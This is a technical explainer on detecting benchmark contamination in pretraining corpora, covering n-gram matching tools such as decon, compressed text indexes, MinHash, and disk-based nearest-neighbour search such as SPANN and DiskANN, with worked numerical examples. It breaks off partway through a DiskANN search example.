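# Disk-based nearest-neighbour search for finding benchmark contamination in pretraining corpora

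## What benchmark contamination is and how a corpus is searched for it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to measure what a language model can do. Its score is useful to the extent that it predicts how the model will do on new problems. Benchmark contamination occurs when the training data contains test questions or equivalent text, so that the score overstates the model's ability on unseen problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leakage into training data and flawed tests as the reasons for abandoning a coding benchmark that had been a standard measure since 2024.

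Test items can reach a training corpus through web pages that quote the questions, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions along with the training ones. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which trained a family of open models on up to 22 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), names these three routes in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

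Developers routinely search their corpora for copies of test questions and delete what they find. Reworded questions are harder to find because there is no fixed string to search for. One method uses a neural network to turn each piece of the corpus into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and then looks up the nearest neighbours of each test question. The lists for a whole pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns, do not fit in a computer's memory, but some software can search them from disk. Nobody appears to have published an audit that searches an entire pretraining corpus this way, so any estimate of what it would find has to combine evidence about the separate steps.

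### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, has a question about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The answer, her daily income, is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars.

An exact duplicate is training text that contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A student who pastes Janet's question into a homework forum creates one, even if the line breaks change.

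A near-duplicate shares most of its wording with the test item but has small edits. For example, the forum post might rename Janet as Maria and replace "per day" with "a day". Long stretches of the original remain between the edits, so a search for shared strings will usually still find it. This search usually uses n-gram overlap, which looks for runs of n consecutive tokens, or of a fixed number of characters, that occur in both the test item and the corpus.

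A semantic duplicate poses the same task as the test item, or one that includes it, in different words or code. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of Janet's question in which the ducks "produce" eggs, Janet "consumes" three at her "morning meal", and the last sentence asks what she "earns". The arithmetic and the answer are unchanged, but the longest runs of words the two versions share, such as "at the farmers' market", are four words long, so a search for ten-token runs finds nothing. A German translation of the question would also be a semantic duplicate.

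The wording can differ even more in code. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, includes one that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The benchmark's solution uses an explicit stack. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a function in a public training corpus that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list and has hardly a line in common with the benchmark's solution.

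How broadly to define the term is a choice. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By that definition, an exercise asking for the income from selling eggs after keeping some back would be a duplicate of Janet's question, whatever the quantities and price. They also count text that supplies the insight needed to solve a problem, and they acknowledge that their definition may partly explain why they found more contamination than earlier studies did. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, distinguishes paraphrases from two less closely related kinds of text, source documents that lack the question-and-answer framing and later discussions of the benchmark, and says that all three inflate scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees. A figure for "semantic contamination" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing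 the definition used to produce it.

### Who can search

For most released models, only the developer has the pretraining corpus and can search it for contamination. Anthropic, for instance, includes a section on decontamination in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published with the model. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because they don't have the data.

When a developer publishes its pretraining data, anyone can search it for benchmark items. The most studied case is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3*, offers access to every training stage, checkpoint and dataset. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to the base model's training data, the largest part of which is a mix of 5.5 trillion tokens. The K2 Team has also released most of its pretraining data, though not the multilingual part. It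 searched that corpus for overlap with benchmarks before training, and states that its method will not find paraphrased or translated items.

Public access to training data has already exposed one leak of paraphrased test questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model deliberately trained on paraphrases of the training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has no training questions, but its whole test set is online under the default label "train". The developers' software relied on that label and treated the test set as training questions. Shortly after release, people reading the published dataset noticed paraphrased GPQA test items in English and German. The developers had not noticed the leak from the scores they tracked during training, because accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA rose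 smoothly from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain within the range of those on other benchmarks. They now check every dataset against a list of genuine training splits, which addresses the cause. They also screen the final mixture by n-gram overlap, which on its own would probably have missed many of these paraphrases.

An auditor without access to the corpus can only probe the model. For example, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, checked whether models score higher on garbled versions of test questions than on intact ones. Such probes do not identify the leaked documents, and Braun reports that probes based on the probabilities a model assigns to text do little better than chance on pretraining-scale data once the comparison is fair.

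### Embeddings, passages and nearest neighbours

An embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that a neural network computes for a piece of text or code. The network has learned to give similar content nearby vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own. A simplified embedding might have only two numbers, the first increasing with how much the text discusses ducks and the second with how much it discusses arithmetic.

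The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b it is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If Janet's question has the vector (3, 4) and a rewording has (4, 3), both vectors have length 5 and their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. The table adds other texts, all with invented vectors.

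| Text in the corpus | Vector | Similarity to Janet's question |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording of the question | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Different word problem, about shop prices | (0, 5) | 0.80 |
| German translation of the question | (5, 1) | 0.75 |
| Article on keeping ducks | (5, 0) | 0.60 |
| Page of tax law | (−4, 3) | 0.00 |

The simplest detector flags every text whose similarity is above a threshold. No threshold works in this example, because any value low enough to flag the translation also flags the shop problem, which is not a duplicate. At 0.7 the detector flags three texts, two of them correctly, so its precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates) is two thirds. Yang and colleagues observed similar difficulties outside this toy example. A reworded history question was hard to distinguish by similarity from other questions in the same subject, and a translation gets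 a rather different vector unless the embedding model was specifically trained in several languages.

They proposed a two-step procedure that later work has largely followed. The first step retrieves the k most similar pieces of the corpus (the top-k) for each test item, whatever their scores. In the second step, a language model acting as a judge (an LLM judge) reads the test item and a retrieved text side by side and decides whether they are duplicates. With k = 3 in the table, a good judge would mark the rewording and the translation as duplicates and reject the shop problem. With k = 2, the translation would not be retrieved, so the judge would never see it.

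The auditor first has to cut the corpus into passages, each of which gets one embedding. A passage might be 256 words of prose or one function of a program. The choice matters because the embedding summarises everything in the passage. If Janet's question, which is about fifty words long, appeared in the middle of a long page on farm economics, it might shift the page's embedding only slightly. The auditor also has to decide which parts of a benchmark item to include in the query. Spiesberger and colleagues searched raw pretraining text with MBPP's questions and solutions separately, but joined the two when searching instruction data, where each record already pairs a prompt with a response.

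### Index recall and detection recall

Comparing the test item with every vector in the corpus is certain to find the nearest passages. Approximate nearest-neighbour (ANN) search instead organises the vectors into an index in advance and examines only a small fraction of them for each query, so it sometimes misses a close one.

Index recall measures how often that happens. If T is the set of the k passages truly nearest to a query and A is the set of k passages the index returns, index recall is |A ∩ T| / k, averaged over queries. An index that returns nine of the ten true nearest neighbours has a recall of 0.9 on that query. Index recall does not depend on whether any of the ten is a duplicate.

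Detection recall is the share of the real contamination in a corpus that the whole procedure finds. Papers on vector search use "recall" to mean index recall, and papers on contamination use it to mean detection recall, but the two can differ widely. If an index returns nine of a query's ten nearest neighbours and misses the only duplicate, index recall for that query is 0.9 and detection recall is zero. An index that returns only the five nearest of the ten has an index recall of 0.5, but it still returns the duplicate if that is the closest passage.

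Index recall is also easier to measure than detection recall. An engineer can compare the index's results with those of an exhaustive search on a sample of queries. Measuring detection recall requires a complete list of the duplicates in the corpus, which doesn't exist for natural text. Researchers can plant duplicates and count how many the search finds, but the result depends on how well the planted duplicates resemble the real ones.

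### Three places to lose a duplicate

The embedding may place a duplicate too far from its test item for the duplicate to be among the true top-k. A better index cannot recover that duplicate, though a larger k may. For problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces, Spiesberger and colleagues found that the closest passage was a duplicate for 28.4% of test items, while 75.9% had at least one duplicate in the top 100 from each training dataset.

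The index may miss a duplicate that belongs to the true top-k. Spiesberger and colleagues avoided this by comparing every test item with every passage they had embedded, but they could embed only 1% of the pretraining data within their budget.

The judge or the threshold may reject a duplicate that the index returned. When the same researchers checked their judge against their own labels, it recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs, but missed 30.4% of the subset pairs from CodeForces and 16.5% of those from MBPP.

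Detection recall can be much lower than the recall of any single step, because the recalls multiply. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 duplicates. If the embedding places 80% of them in the top-k, 800 remain. If the index returns 90% of those, 720 remain, and if the judge accepts 80% of those, 576 remain. Detection recall is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58%.

Multiplying rates from separate tests in this way assumes that the losses are independent. They may well not be, since a heavily disguised duplicate is likely to be hard for both the embedding and the judge to detect. The procedure could find as many as 800 of the 1,000 duplicates if the same ones fail at every step, but only 500 if each step loses different ones. The middle factor is also uncertain, because published index recall is an average over all near neighbours, and duplicates may be easier or harder to find than the average.

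Cleaning a corpus requires finding every duplicate, but identifying which test items are compromised requires finding only one duplicate of each. If the search finds each duplicate with 58% probability, and detections are again independent, it has roughly a 92% chance of finding at least one duplicate of an item that has three in the corpus.

### Why memory is the obstacle

The test items take up almost no space. The version of MBPP that Spiesberger and colleagues used, for example, has 257 tasks. The embeddings of the corpus, however, are too large to fit in a server's memory. A passage of 256 words is roughly 350 tokens, so the 22 trillion tokens of the K2 corpus would make about 60 billion passages. An embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers occupies 4 kilobytes, which is more than the passage itself. Sixty billion embeddings need about 250 terabytes, not counting the index, and a large server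 has a few terabytes of memory.

An auditor with a fixed list of benchmarks could compare each new vector with the test items immediately, record the best matches and discard the vector. Checking another benchmark later would require embedding the whole corpus again. Storing the vectors avoids this. Disk-based (or out-of-core) search keeps the vectors and most of the index on a solid-state drive, with only a small summary in memory.

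## Exact and near-exact text matching over whole corpora

Comparing strings takes far less computation than embedding passages, so developers can check every document they train on. Searching embeddings is worth the extra computation only if it finds contamination that string matching misses. String matching reliably finds verbatim copies and raises few false alarms when the matched strings are long, but it misses copies that have been slightly reworded.

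### How n-gram rules work

*MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper about an openly licensed pretraining dataset, describes a typical n-gram test. The procedure converts the test items to lower case, splits them into tokens and drops common words such as "the". It then lists every run of 13 consecutive tokens and discards those that are only exam instructions or formatting. It also discards runs that occur in the benchmark's own training questions, so that legitimate practice material does not count as a leak. Finally, it searches the corpus for the remaining runs.

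OpenAI used 13-grams in its 2020 GPT-3 paper and 50-character strings in its 2023 GPT-4 report. The length is a compromise, because short strings recur by chance in unrelated text, while a single edit anywhere in a long string prevents a match.

Developers also differ considerably on how much overlap makes a document contaminated. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft model, uses a rule under which a single shared 13-gram is enough, and if there is none, the program counts shared 7-grams instead. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a much more lenient filter, which discards a document only if at least 80% of its own 13-grams occur in the evaluation text. The filter removed 730,437 of the 931 million documents in RedPajama, a public training corpus, and 84% of the removed documents came from GitHub. A long web page that quotes one test question in full would pass this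 filter, because most of its 13-grams come from the rest of the page.

The stricter rule has the opposite problem, since unrelated exams share stock answer options. Phi-4's developers therefore keep a list of common 13-grams to ignore, including "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii". Web pages also repeat a lot of boilerplate. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single drop-down menu of month names that appears 156,000 times in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A test question that listed the months in order could match all of those copies.

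### How few changes defeat a match

One question in OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, reads "A red-tailed hawk is searching for prey ...", and the student chooses between an eagle, a cow, a gecko and a deer. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the question is quoted in a research paper in the Pile, a public training corpus, and exact search finds that copy easily.

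Someone might replace "searching" with "looking", and then also replace "is most likely to" with "will probably". The table shows how many strings from the original question, excluding the answer options, remain after each edit.

| Unit of matching | Original question | After the first edit | After both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 words | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 characters, starting at each word | 5 | 0 | 0 |
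| 8 words | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 words | 11 | 6 | 0 |

The question is only 15 words long, so all three of its 13-grams contain "searching", and replacing that word breaks them all. After both edits, the longest shared run is four words, "A red-tailed hawk is". The answer is still the gecko. A longer question needs more edits, but changing every nth word always breaks every n-gram.

### The Olmo 3 procedure

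For Olmo 3, Ai2 wrote a tool called decon, which other developers have since adopted. Decon holds the benchmarks' n-grams in memory and reads the training data once, looking up n-grams at regular intervals in each document. When one matches, it extends the match in both directions and records which of the test item's n-grams it finds. It tolerates some edits and abandons a test item only after 11 misses.

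Decon then computes an overlap score for the question:

overlap = (total weight of the question's n-grams found in the document) / (total weight of all the question's n-grams)

Decon gives more weight to n-grams that few test items contain, so stock phrases contribute little. It scores the answer and any accompanying passage separately from the question. When there is no passage, the question supplies 75% of the final score by default and the answer 25%, but the answer counts for more if the question is short. The answer also has to appear near the question.

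Ai2's *Decon* can find a question in the middle of messy text. Its documentation describes a demonstration in which it found a question about a silvered lens in a run-on list of physics problems with no punctuation. In the same demonstration, it processed 5.2 million web documents in under four minutes and flagged 1,851 of them.

Ai2 needed several attempts to get the matching right. An early version missed copies of SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because of a preprocessing error. It also mishandled DROP, whose short questions refer to a longer passage. Ai2 fixed both by scoring the question, answer and passage separately. If nobody had noticed these problems, the low counts would have looked like evidence of clean data.

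Earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so Ai2 concentrated on midtraining, a late stage that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data, and on the long-context data that followed. The much larger pretraining mix did not get the same treatment.

In the midtraining data, decon found entire validation and test sets inside existing public datasets, often with template text inserted between the fields. To measure the effect, Ai2 trained one model on the original data and another on the cleaned data, with 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on cleaned data scored substantially lower on DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics benchmark Minerva. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate practice, since decon also removed training questions, including more than 60,000 from DROP. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on cleaned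 data scored higher on it. Following another team's explanation, Ai2 attributes this to a mismatch between the formats of the leaked questions and the test.

The K2 Team ran a modified version of decon on its whole training corpus. The team lengthened the n-grams for questions from five tokens to eight and removed every document that scored at least 0.85. With these settings, replacing "searching" with "looking" would leave three of the hawk question's eight n-grams intact. If all eight have equal weight and the answer still matches, decon's default formula gives a score of about 0.67, so the document would stay in the corpus.

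The matches in *K2-Horizon* fit this calculation. The team removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact copies. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and its successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the total. The team found no matches for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA.

### Searching for exact strings from disk

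Decon has to reread the whole corpus whenever someone adds a benchmark. The alternative is to index the corpus once and keep the index on disk, so anyone can look up new strings later.

A suffix array is the standard index for exact text matching. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a string are therefore next to each other, and a program can find them by binary search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. If the list is on disk, each step can require a separate read, and a disk read is roughly a thousand times slower than a memory read.

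*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reduced each exact lookup to one disk read. Its program keeps a sparse sample of the sorted index in memory, uses it to find the right block, and reads only that block from disk. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of exact lookups finished within 0.34 milliseconds. The index occupied 21.6 terabytes even after compression.

Xu and colleagues instead used a much smaller structure called an FM-index, which stores the corpus in a rearranged and compressed form. In the example "banana$", the marker $ ends the text and sorts before every letter. The table lists the text from each position to the end, in alphabetical order, along with the character just before that position.

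| Row | Text from this position on | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $ | a |
| 1 | a$ | n |
| 2 | ana$ | n |
| 3 | anana$ | b |
| 4 | banana$ | $ |
| 5 | na$ | a |
| 6 | nana$ | a |

The index stores only the right-hand column, "annb$aa", and some small auxiliary tables. One of these, C, gives the number of characters in the text that sort before each letter: 1 for a, 4 for b and 5 for n. These numbers are also the rows where each letter's section of the sorted table starts.

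To count "ana", the program works backwards from its last letter. Rows 1 to 3 begin with a. In those rows the right-hand column contains n twice, so "na" occurs twice, in rows 5 and 6. Both rows have an a in the right-hand column, so "ana" also occurs twice. Those two a's are the second and third in the column, so they correspond to the second and third rows that begin with a, which are rows 2 and 3.

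In general, suppose the current matches occupy the rows from l up to, but not including, h. Adding a character c in front changes the range to

C[c] + rank(c, l) up to, but not including, C[c] + rank(c, h),

where rank(c, i) is the number of times c occurs in the right-hand column above row i. The size of the final range is the number of occurrences. The number of steps depends on the length of the query and not on the size of the corpus.

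Counting matches can establish that a string is present, but an auditor will usually want to read the document too, so the index also stores every 32nd entry of the suffix array and every 64th entry of its inverse. The program uses these samples to locate a match and rebuild the surrounding text character by character, so it needs no separate copy of the corpus.

Xu and colleagues built an index of 45.6 terabytes of text that takes up 20.1 terabytes, or 44% of the text's size. The suffix-array index in the earlier Infini-gram system was about six times the size of its corpus. Building the new index took 50 days on one machine, and would take 19 hours on 75 machines. The files stay on disk and queries need almost no memory, but the saving in space makes queries slower. Counting the occurrences of a 50-character string in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of about 17 terabytes, took an average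 of 1.7 seconds, and rebuilding 3,000 characters of a document took 4.5 seconds.

### Contamination rates in web corpora

With this index, Xu and colleagues tested 24 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 test items from each. They took 50-character substrings of each question, starting one at every word, and looked up each substring in the corpus. For benchmarks based on a passage they used the passage instead. If S is the set of substrings, the contamination score is

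η = (number of substrings in S that occur at least once in the corpus) / |S|

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for eight of the benchmarks. The last two columns cover separate Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | CC-2025-05 | CC-2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
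| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| OpenbookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MBPP | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The paper's detailed counts differ from these rates for some benchmarks. For example, they include 76 dirty GSM8K questions out of 1,000 in CC-2025-05, which would be 7.6%.

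Older benchmarks built from encyclopaedia articles and school exams have leaked most, while the coding benchmarks look almost uncontaminated. Rates can also change sharply between crawls, with SQuAD rising from 2.7% to 33.0% and GSM8K falling from 5.5% to 0.8%. A small number of pages can cause swings of this size. Most of the GSM8K matches came from one online dataset, which reuses the questions with deliberately incorrect solutions to test whether models notice the errors. The AIME percentages are unstable because the test has only 30 questions, so three questions make up 10%.

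False matches were rare. Xu and colleagues had a language model read each dirty item alongside the matching text, and it classified between 1% and 3.1% of the items as unrelated, depending on the corpus. These were mostly very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" from a commonsense benchmark, which also occurs in unrelated dialogue. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with their correct answer in the benchmark's own format.

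The search is case-sensitive and matches exact characters, so the true number of copies is probably somewhat higher than the table shows. The table also covers text that was on the web or in a public corpus, and a developer may have removed some of it before training.

### MinHash and near-duplicate documents

MinHash compares whole documents without requiring any particular string to match. It first breaks each document into overlapping n-grams, called shingles. The similarity of two documents, called the Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. Comparing every pair directly would take far too long for a corpus with billions of documents.

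The method gives each document a short signature. A hash function assigns a pseudo-random number to every shingle, and the program records the smallest number in the document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, s. The program repeats the process with many hash functions, and the resulting list of smallest numbers is the signature.

Locality-sensitive hashing then splits the signature into b bands of r numbers each. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability s^r, so they disagree on all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that they become a candidate pair is

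1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For Olmo 3, Ai2 used shingles of five tokens and 26 bands of 11 numbers. If two documents have a similarity of 0.9, the chance that they agree on a given band, s^r, is 0.9^11, or about 0.314. The chance that they disagree on all 26 bands is 0.686^26, about 0.00006, so the method almost always finds the pair. At a similarity of 0.5, s^r is about 0.0005, and the chance of finding the pair is 1.3%. At 0.8, Ai2's target, it is about 90%.

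These settings are good for removing near-identical web pages, which was Ai2's goal. Ai2 split 12.7 billion documents into 32 groups, ran MinHash within each group, checked the candidates' actual similarity, and removed 24% of the documents. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison across tens of billions of documents in a single pass.

MinHash is much less useful for finding test questions. The hawk question has 11 five-word shingles, and the version with "looking" shares six of them. Their Jaccard similarity is 6/16, or 0.375, which gives them about a 0.05% chance of becoming a candidate pair under Ai2's settings. Similarity is usually even lower in real cases, because the question is a small part of a longer page. If a document with 1,000 shingles contains an exact copy of the question, the similarity between the two is 0.011. Deduplication also keeps one copy of each document, so a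 leaked test that appears on 500 identical pages would still be in the corpus.

### Why a low count does not show that a corpus is clean

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran decon over about 62 million web documents (some 60 billion tokens) to look for nine benchmarks. The tool flagged 243 documents, about four per million. The researchers removed them and described the resulting training data as free of contamination.

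The check covered every document, so the result is good evidence that few verbatim copies were present. By contrast, the 1% sample that Spiesberger and colleagues embedded would have had only a 1% chance of including a test item that had leaked through a single page.

The number of flagged documents is a poor measure of how many test items have leaked, because one document can contain many. The 243 documents in FLUX contained 517 matches with test items, and 966 documents in the K2 corpus produced 5,218 matches with GSM8K. A benchmark of a few hundred questions could leak in full through one page, and the proportion of documents flagged would still look negligible.

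Counts also vary widely between runs of the same tool. Decon's demonstration run found MMLU questions in 278 of 5.2 million documents, a rate nearly 30 times that of FLUX. The two runs used different data and may have used different thresholds, and the published counts are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

A corpus containing a thorough paraphrase of every test question could produce the same match count as a corpus containing none. The K2 Team's count of zero for GPQA Diamond, for instance, rules out close copies of those questions but not paraphrases like those in Soofi S's training data.

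There is reason to expect reworded test questions in these corpora, because about three quarters of the tokens that the K2 Team kept from one large family of web datasets are synthetic. They consist of rephrased pages, translations, and questions and answers generated from web documents. If a source page contained a test question, the rephrased page may well contain a reworded version of it.

After the decontamination step in FLUX, Gowtham and colleagues trained a classifier to favour pages whose embeddings were close to the training questions of the same nine benchmarks. Paraphrased test questions would probably also score well, so the selection could make them more common in the final corpus than in the original pool. The researchers report no search for such paraphrases.

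### Allowing for substituted words

Yoneda and colleagues extend exact search to cover some rewording. They represent each word by a vector and search for phrases whose words are similar to the query's, in the same order. The number of possible phrases grows exponentially with the length of the query, so their program builds them one word at a time and drops any beginning that does not occur in the corpus. In the 1.4-trillion-token corpus, 95% of these searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

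If c₁, c₂ and so on are the cosine similarities of the corresponding words, the similarity of two phrases of equal length is

1 − log_β(Σ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1) + 1), with β = 10,000.

The formula gives a score close to the lowest word similarity, so one badly matched word is enough to reject a phrase. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the score is 0.62. Inserted and deleted words lower the score further, but "the" and "of" lower it less than more informative words do.

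Yoneda and colleagues report that the method finds benchmark contamination that exact search misses. It could plausibly match "looking for prey" with "searching for prey". However, the medal example shows that replacing a word with a similar one can change a phrase's meaning, so a human or a language model still has to check the matches. The method also depends on word order, so it is unlikely to connect the original hawk question with "Which of these animals would a hunting red-tailed hawk probably attack?". It also cannot recognise two programs that do the same job with different code.

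## How nearest-neighbour search works from disk

A vector index records which embeddings lie near one another, and the search program uses that record to decide which few to read. The index can't rely on sorted order, as a suffix array does, because two similar embeddings may differ slightly in every number.

An index on disk needs to answer each query with few reads, because a solid-state drive takes a few hundred microseconds to answer a random read and transfers at least one page (usually 4 kilobytes) each time. In *DiskANN*, Subramanya, Devvrit and colleagues aimed for a few dozen reads per query, in fewer than ten rounds. They estimated that an index designed for memory would need several hundred reads if it were simply moved to disk.

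Most of these systems measure Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), so ranking neighbours by either measure gives the same order. A cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of about 0.28.

### Partitioned indexes

A partitioned index, or inverted file, divides the vectors into groups, usually by k-means clustering. This method starts with provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. The final centres, called centroids, stay in memory. The vectors assigned to each centroid form a list on disk.

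To answer a query, the program finds the few centroids nearest to it, reads their lists, and computes the exact distance to every vector in those lists. With N vectors in K lists, probing p lists means reading about pN/K vectors. For a billion vectors in a million lists, probing ten lists means reading about 10,000 vectors.

This method can miss a neighbour that lies just across the boundary between two groups. Suppose centroid A is at (0, 0) and centroid B is at (10, 0), so the boundary is the line x = 5. A test item at (4.8, 0) is nearer to A, but its paraphrase at (5.1, 0) is in B's list. If the program probes only one list, it reads A's and returns some other vector, perhaps one at (4, 0), which is more than twice as far from the test item as the paraphrase is. Probing both lists would find the paraphrase but require reading more data from disk.

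In *SPANN*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. When their program builds the index, it copies a vector into up to eight lists if other centroids are almost as close to it as the nearest one. The paraphrase is 4.9 from B and 5.1 from A, so a rule that tolerated a 10% difference would put it in both lists. The program skips a list if its centroid is closer to the centroid of a list already chosen than to the vector, because a query would probably search both lists anyway.

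The second change is to vary the number of probes. SPANN reads an additional list only if its centroid is nearly as close to the query as the nearest centroid is. With a 10% tolerance, a query at (4.8, 0) would probe both lists, and a query at (1, 0) would probe only A's.

Queries differ greatly in how many lists they need. In a test on a million image vectors, probing six lists found the nearest neighbour for about 82% of queries, but finding it for 99% required probing 114.

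SPANN also keeps its lists short, at no more than 12 kilobytes for vectors of one-byte numbers, so that each takes only a few page reads. Short lists require many centroids, about 10% to 12% of the number of vectors. A billion vectors therefore need over 100 million centroids, and SPANN searches them with a separate index in memory.

### Product quantization

The other main design, the graph index, uses compressed copies in memory to estimate distances to many vectors that it never reads from disk. The compression method is usually product quantization, which cuts each vector into short subvectors and replaces each one with the number of the most similar entry in a codebook. Each subvector position has its own codebook, built by running k-means on the subvectors at that position.

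For example, the vector x = (3, 1, 6, 2) can be cut into (3, 1) and (6, 2). Each half has its own codebook with four entries. The table also gives the squared distances from each half of a query, q = (4, 1, 6, 3), to the entries in the matching codebook.

| Entry | First codebook | Squared distance from (4, 1) | Second codebook | Squared distance from (6, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 17 | (1, 1) | 29 |
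| 1 | (3, 2) | 2 | (2, 6) | 25 |
| 2 | (6, 1) | 4 | (5, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 5) | 25 | (7, 7) | 17 |

The entry closest to (3, 1) is number 1, and the entry closest to (6, 2) is number 2, so the code for x is (1, 2). Each entry number takes two bits, so the code takes four bits, compared with 16 bytes for the original four numbers at four bytes each.

The program computes the table's distances once per query. It can then estimate the squared distance to any vector by adding one value from the table for each subvector, which for x gives 2 + 2 = 4. The true squared distance is 2. The estimate is too high because x's code stands for (3, 2, 5, 2), which differs from x in two places.

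The error can be worse. The vector y = (2, 3, 5, 1) has the same code as x, so a program using only the codes cannot distinguish them. The estimate for y is therefore also 4, but y's true squared distance from the query is 13.

Real codebooks usually have 256 entries, so each subvector takes one byte. If each subvector holds eight numbers, a 1,024-number embedding shrinks from 4,096 bytes to 128.

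Searching only compressed vectors is too inaccurate for high recall. Subramanya and colleagues tested an inverted-file index that kept only compressed vectors for a billion images. It returned the true nearest neighbour for at most 37% of queries when each vector was compressed to 16 bytes, and 63% at 32 bytes. Disk-based systems therefore use the compressed vectors to choose candidates and then check the candidates' full vectors.

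### How DiskANN builds its graph

In a graph index, each vector is a node with links to some of the others. A search starts at a fixed node and repeatedly moves to nodes closer to the query. Every step may require a disk read, so the graph needs links that let the search reach the area around the query in few steps.

DiskANN's graph is called Vamana. Construction begins by giving every node R random links, where R is the maximum number allowed. The fixed starting node is the medoid, the most central vector in the collection. The program then takes the vectors in random order and does the following for each vector p:

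1. It searches the current graph for p and records every node it visits on the way.
2. It links p to the nearest of these nodes, p*, and discards every other candidate p′ for which α × d(p*, p′) ≤ d(p, p′), where d is distance. It repeats this with the nearest remaining candidate until none are left or p has R links.
3. It adds a link back to p from each of p's new neighbours. If a neighbour then has more than R links, the program prunes that neighbour's links by the same rule.

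The pruning rule removes links that a short detour can replace. Suppose that p is at position 0 on a line and the candidates are at 1, 2 and 7. The program first links p to the node at 1. With α = 1, it discards the other two because both are closer to 1 than to p. With α = 1.2, it still discards the node at 2, since 1.2 × 1 is less than 2, but keeps the node at 7, since 1.2 × 6 = 7.2 is more than 7. The link from 0 to 7 is a shortcut that saves steps during a search.

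Vamana makes one pass over the data with α = 1 and a second with a larger value, such as 1.2. Searches on the resulting graph took a half to a third as many rounds of reads as searches on HNSW and NSG, two earlier kinds of graph.

A billion full vectors do not fit in a workstation's memory during construction either. Subramanya and colleagues assigned each vector to the two nearest of 40 clusters, built a graph for each cluster, and combined all the links. This took about five days and less than 64 gigabytes of memory. Building one graph directly took two days but needed about 1,100 gigabytes.

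### Following a query through the graph

DiskANN keeps the compressed vectors in memory. On disk, it stores a record for each node containing the node's full vector followed by the IDs of its neighbours, so one read fetches both the node's exact position and the nodes the search can visit next.

The program keeps a list of the L closest candidates found so far, ranked by estimated distance. It repeatedly reads the record of the closest unread candidate, and stops when the list has no unread candidates left. The table shows an example search from node S with L = 3 and invented distances.

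| Record read | Exact distance to query | Neighbours (estimated distance) | Candidate list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 9.0 | A (6.0), B (7.0) | A, B, S |
| A | 6.2 | C (3.0), E (5.0) | C, E, A |
| C | 2.6 | A (6.0), D (2.5) | D, C, E |
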